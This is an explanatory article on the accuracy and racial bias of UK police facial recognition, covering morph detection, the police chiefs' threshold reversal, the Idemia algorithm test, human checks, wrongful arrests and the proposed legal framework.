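A *morphed* photograph blends two people's faces so that software may match it to both. If officials put one in a passport, both people may be able to travel on it. NIST reported in 2025 that the best detectors working from a single photograph could catch all the morphs made with software they had trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. They could catch well under 40% of morphs made with unfamiliar software. Detectors that could also compare the photograph with a trusted picture of the applicant caught 72% to 90%. A passport office can't choose which software a forger uses, so it should plan mainly around the results for unfamiliar software.

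These tests cover cases that an average leaves out, but they can miss ordinary failures. A system that stopped every mask and morph could still list innocent Black women as possible matches far more often than innocent White men.

### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned about the bias in the Cognitec software in September 2024, from an earlier stage of the laboratory's work. Using internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

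The council's documents acknowledge both a significant reduction in bias by race, age and sex and "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database later said that the council had gone back to the old threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

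At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Whether the reversal was justified depends largely on how many of the other 10,500 included the right person, which can't be determined from the published percentages. On the laboratory's clear photographs, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose about 7% of the correct matches and remove every false positive. But pictures from real investigations are often blurred or badly lit, which can lower the scores of correct matches, so police may have lost many good leads.

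An engineer would want that count before choosing a threshold, and a fairness researcher would want it for each group. Even with those counts, they could disagree about how many more offenders the system would have to identify to justify putting one more innocent person under suspicion.

Neither the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the evaluation suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. The *Summary* states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, and only thresholds in that range do this in the laboratory's results. Those are also the thresholds with large differences between groups.

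Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to an official answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Police*. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated December 5, the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said the office had learned of it only the week before.

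Essex police responded differently to evidence of bias in live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force suspended its cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

### A replacement that made no errors in the test

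The government has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' pictures in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, it also returned no false positives, so there was no difference between groups.

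Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

The perfect result also depends on the test, in which every correct match scored well above every wrong one. The police database has about 100 times as many photographs, which gives each innocent person many more chances of resembling somebody, so the highest wrong scores will probably rise. Blurred pictures will lower some of the correct scores. Together, these changes could close the gap between correct and wrong scores.

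The test is also too small to rule out rare errors. Even if none of 60 Black women produces a false match, as many as 5% of all Black women could have faces that tend to produce one. The Home Office wrote in its 2025 summary that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it was describing the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is further from what the laboratory found.

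In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but it now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

### What human checking can catch

Under police guidance, a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both compare the faces, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. The government relied on these checks when it kept the old software in use. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary to examine how police use the software.

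The inspectorate published its findings on November 11, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to confirm matches before acting on them. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still be falsely matched.

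According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't show how many matches were correct. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had previously told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation.

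Checking a match by eye is difficult because the software has already picked out the most similar faces from millions. A larger database is likely to contain a closer innocent lookalike. Any strong resemblance an officer sees is partly a result of the search, so the officer's agreement adds less evidence than an independent identification would.

Officers may also learn from experience to trust the software too much. Suppose that police make 1,000 searches for White people and 1,000 for Black women, that 100 people in each set are in the database, and that the laboratory's rates for 0.80 apply. Each set of searches would give about 99 correct matches, but the searches for White people would give less than one false match, while those for Black women would give 89. An officer who had mostly searched for White people would have little reason to expect that nearly half of the matches for Black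 women were wrong.

Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database to the police chiefs' council. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes one such arrest. Facial recognition software confused Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer living in Southampton, with another man of South Asian heritage. Police then arrested Choudhury for a burglary in a city he had never visited and held him for almost ten hours.

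The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, and attributes such errors as much to people as to machines. Most of the misidentifications it describes involved people who weren't white, but one victim was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. Calculating an error rate from the nine cases would require knowing how many searches police made and how many wrongful arrests never came to light.

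False matches can also harm people who aren't arrested. The Federation of American Scientists describes a retail chain whose staff confronted customers, banned some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. Federal regulators found more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. London activist Shaun Thompson says police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras misidentified him, although they didn't arrest him.

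### What better accuracy would not settle

Many critics would still object if the software never made a mistake. Live cameras scan everyone who walks past, and a perfectly accurate system could track a protester or a journalist more effectively than a faulty one. The *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* from Statewatch, a civil liberties group, calls for a ban on most uses of the technology. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that police and private companies have expanded the use of facial recognition with no specific law to govern it.

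A low error rate can be a sign of extensive surveillance. In a five-month trial, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about seven incorrect alerts per million faces, but about one for every 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate. Critics of surveillance would worry more about the million or more scans of people police had no reason to look for.

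Accurate software can't correct unequal decisions about whom to scan. South Wales officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for that face immediately. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that 24% of the people officers chose for these checks in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. The figures cover only 271 people and don't explain why officers chose them, but the force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality.

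Supporters reply that the technology catches dangerous people. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are direct evidence of a benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because comparing one area before and after can't show what would have happened without the cameras.

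On November 4, 2026, the government announced a law that would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Under the law, police could use facial recognition only where it was proportionate and based on intelligence, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies and similar technologies. The announcement doesn't mention tests for spoofing or morphed photographs.

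William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies and welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also said that facial recognition conflicts directly with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly. The government still has to explain how it will define necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a use is acceptable. Webster expects the details in a Police Reform Bill, which ministers have not yet put before Parliament.
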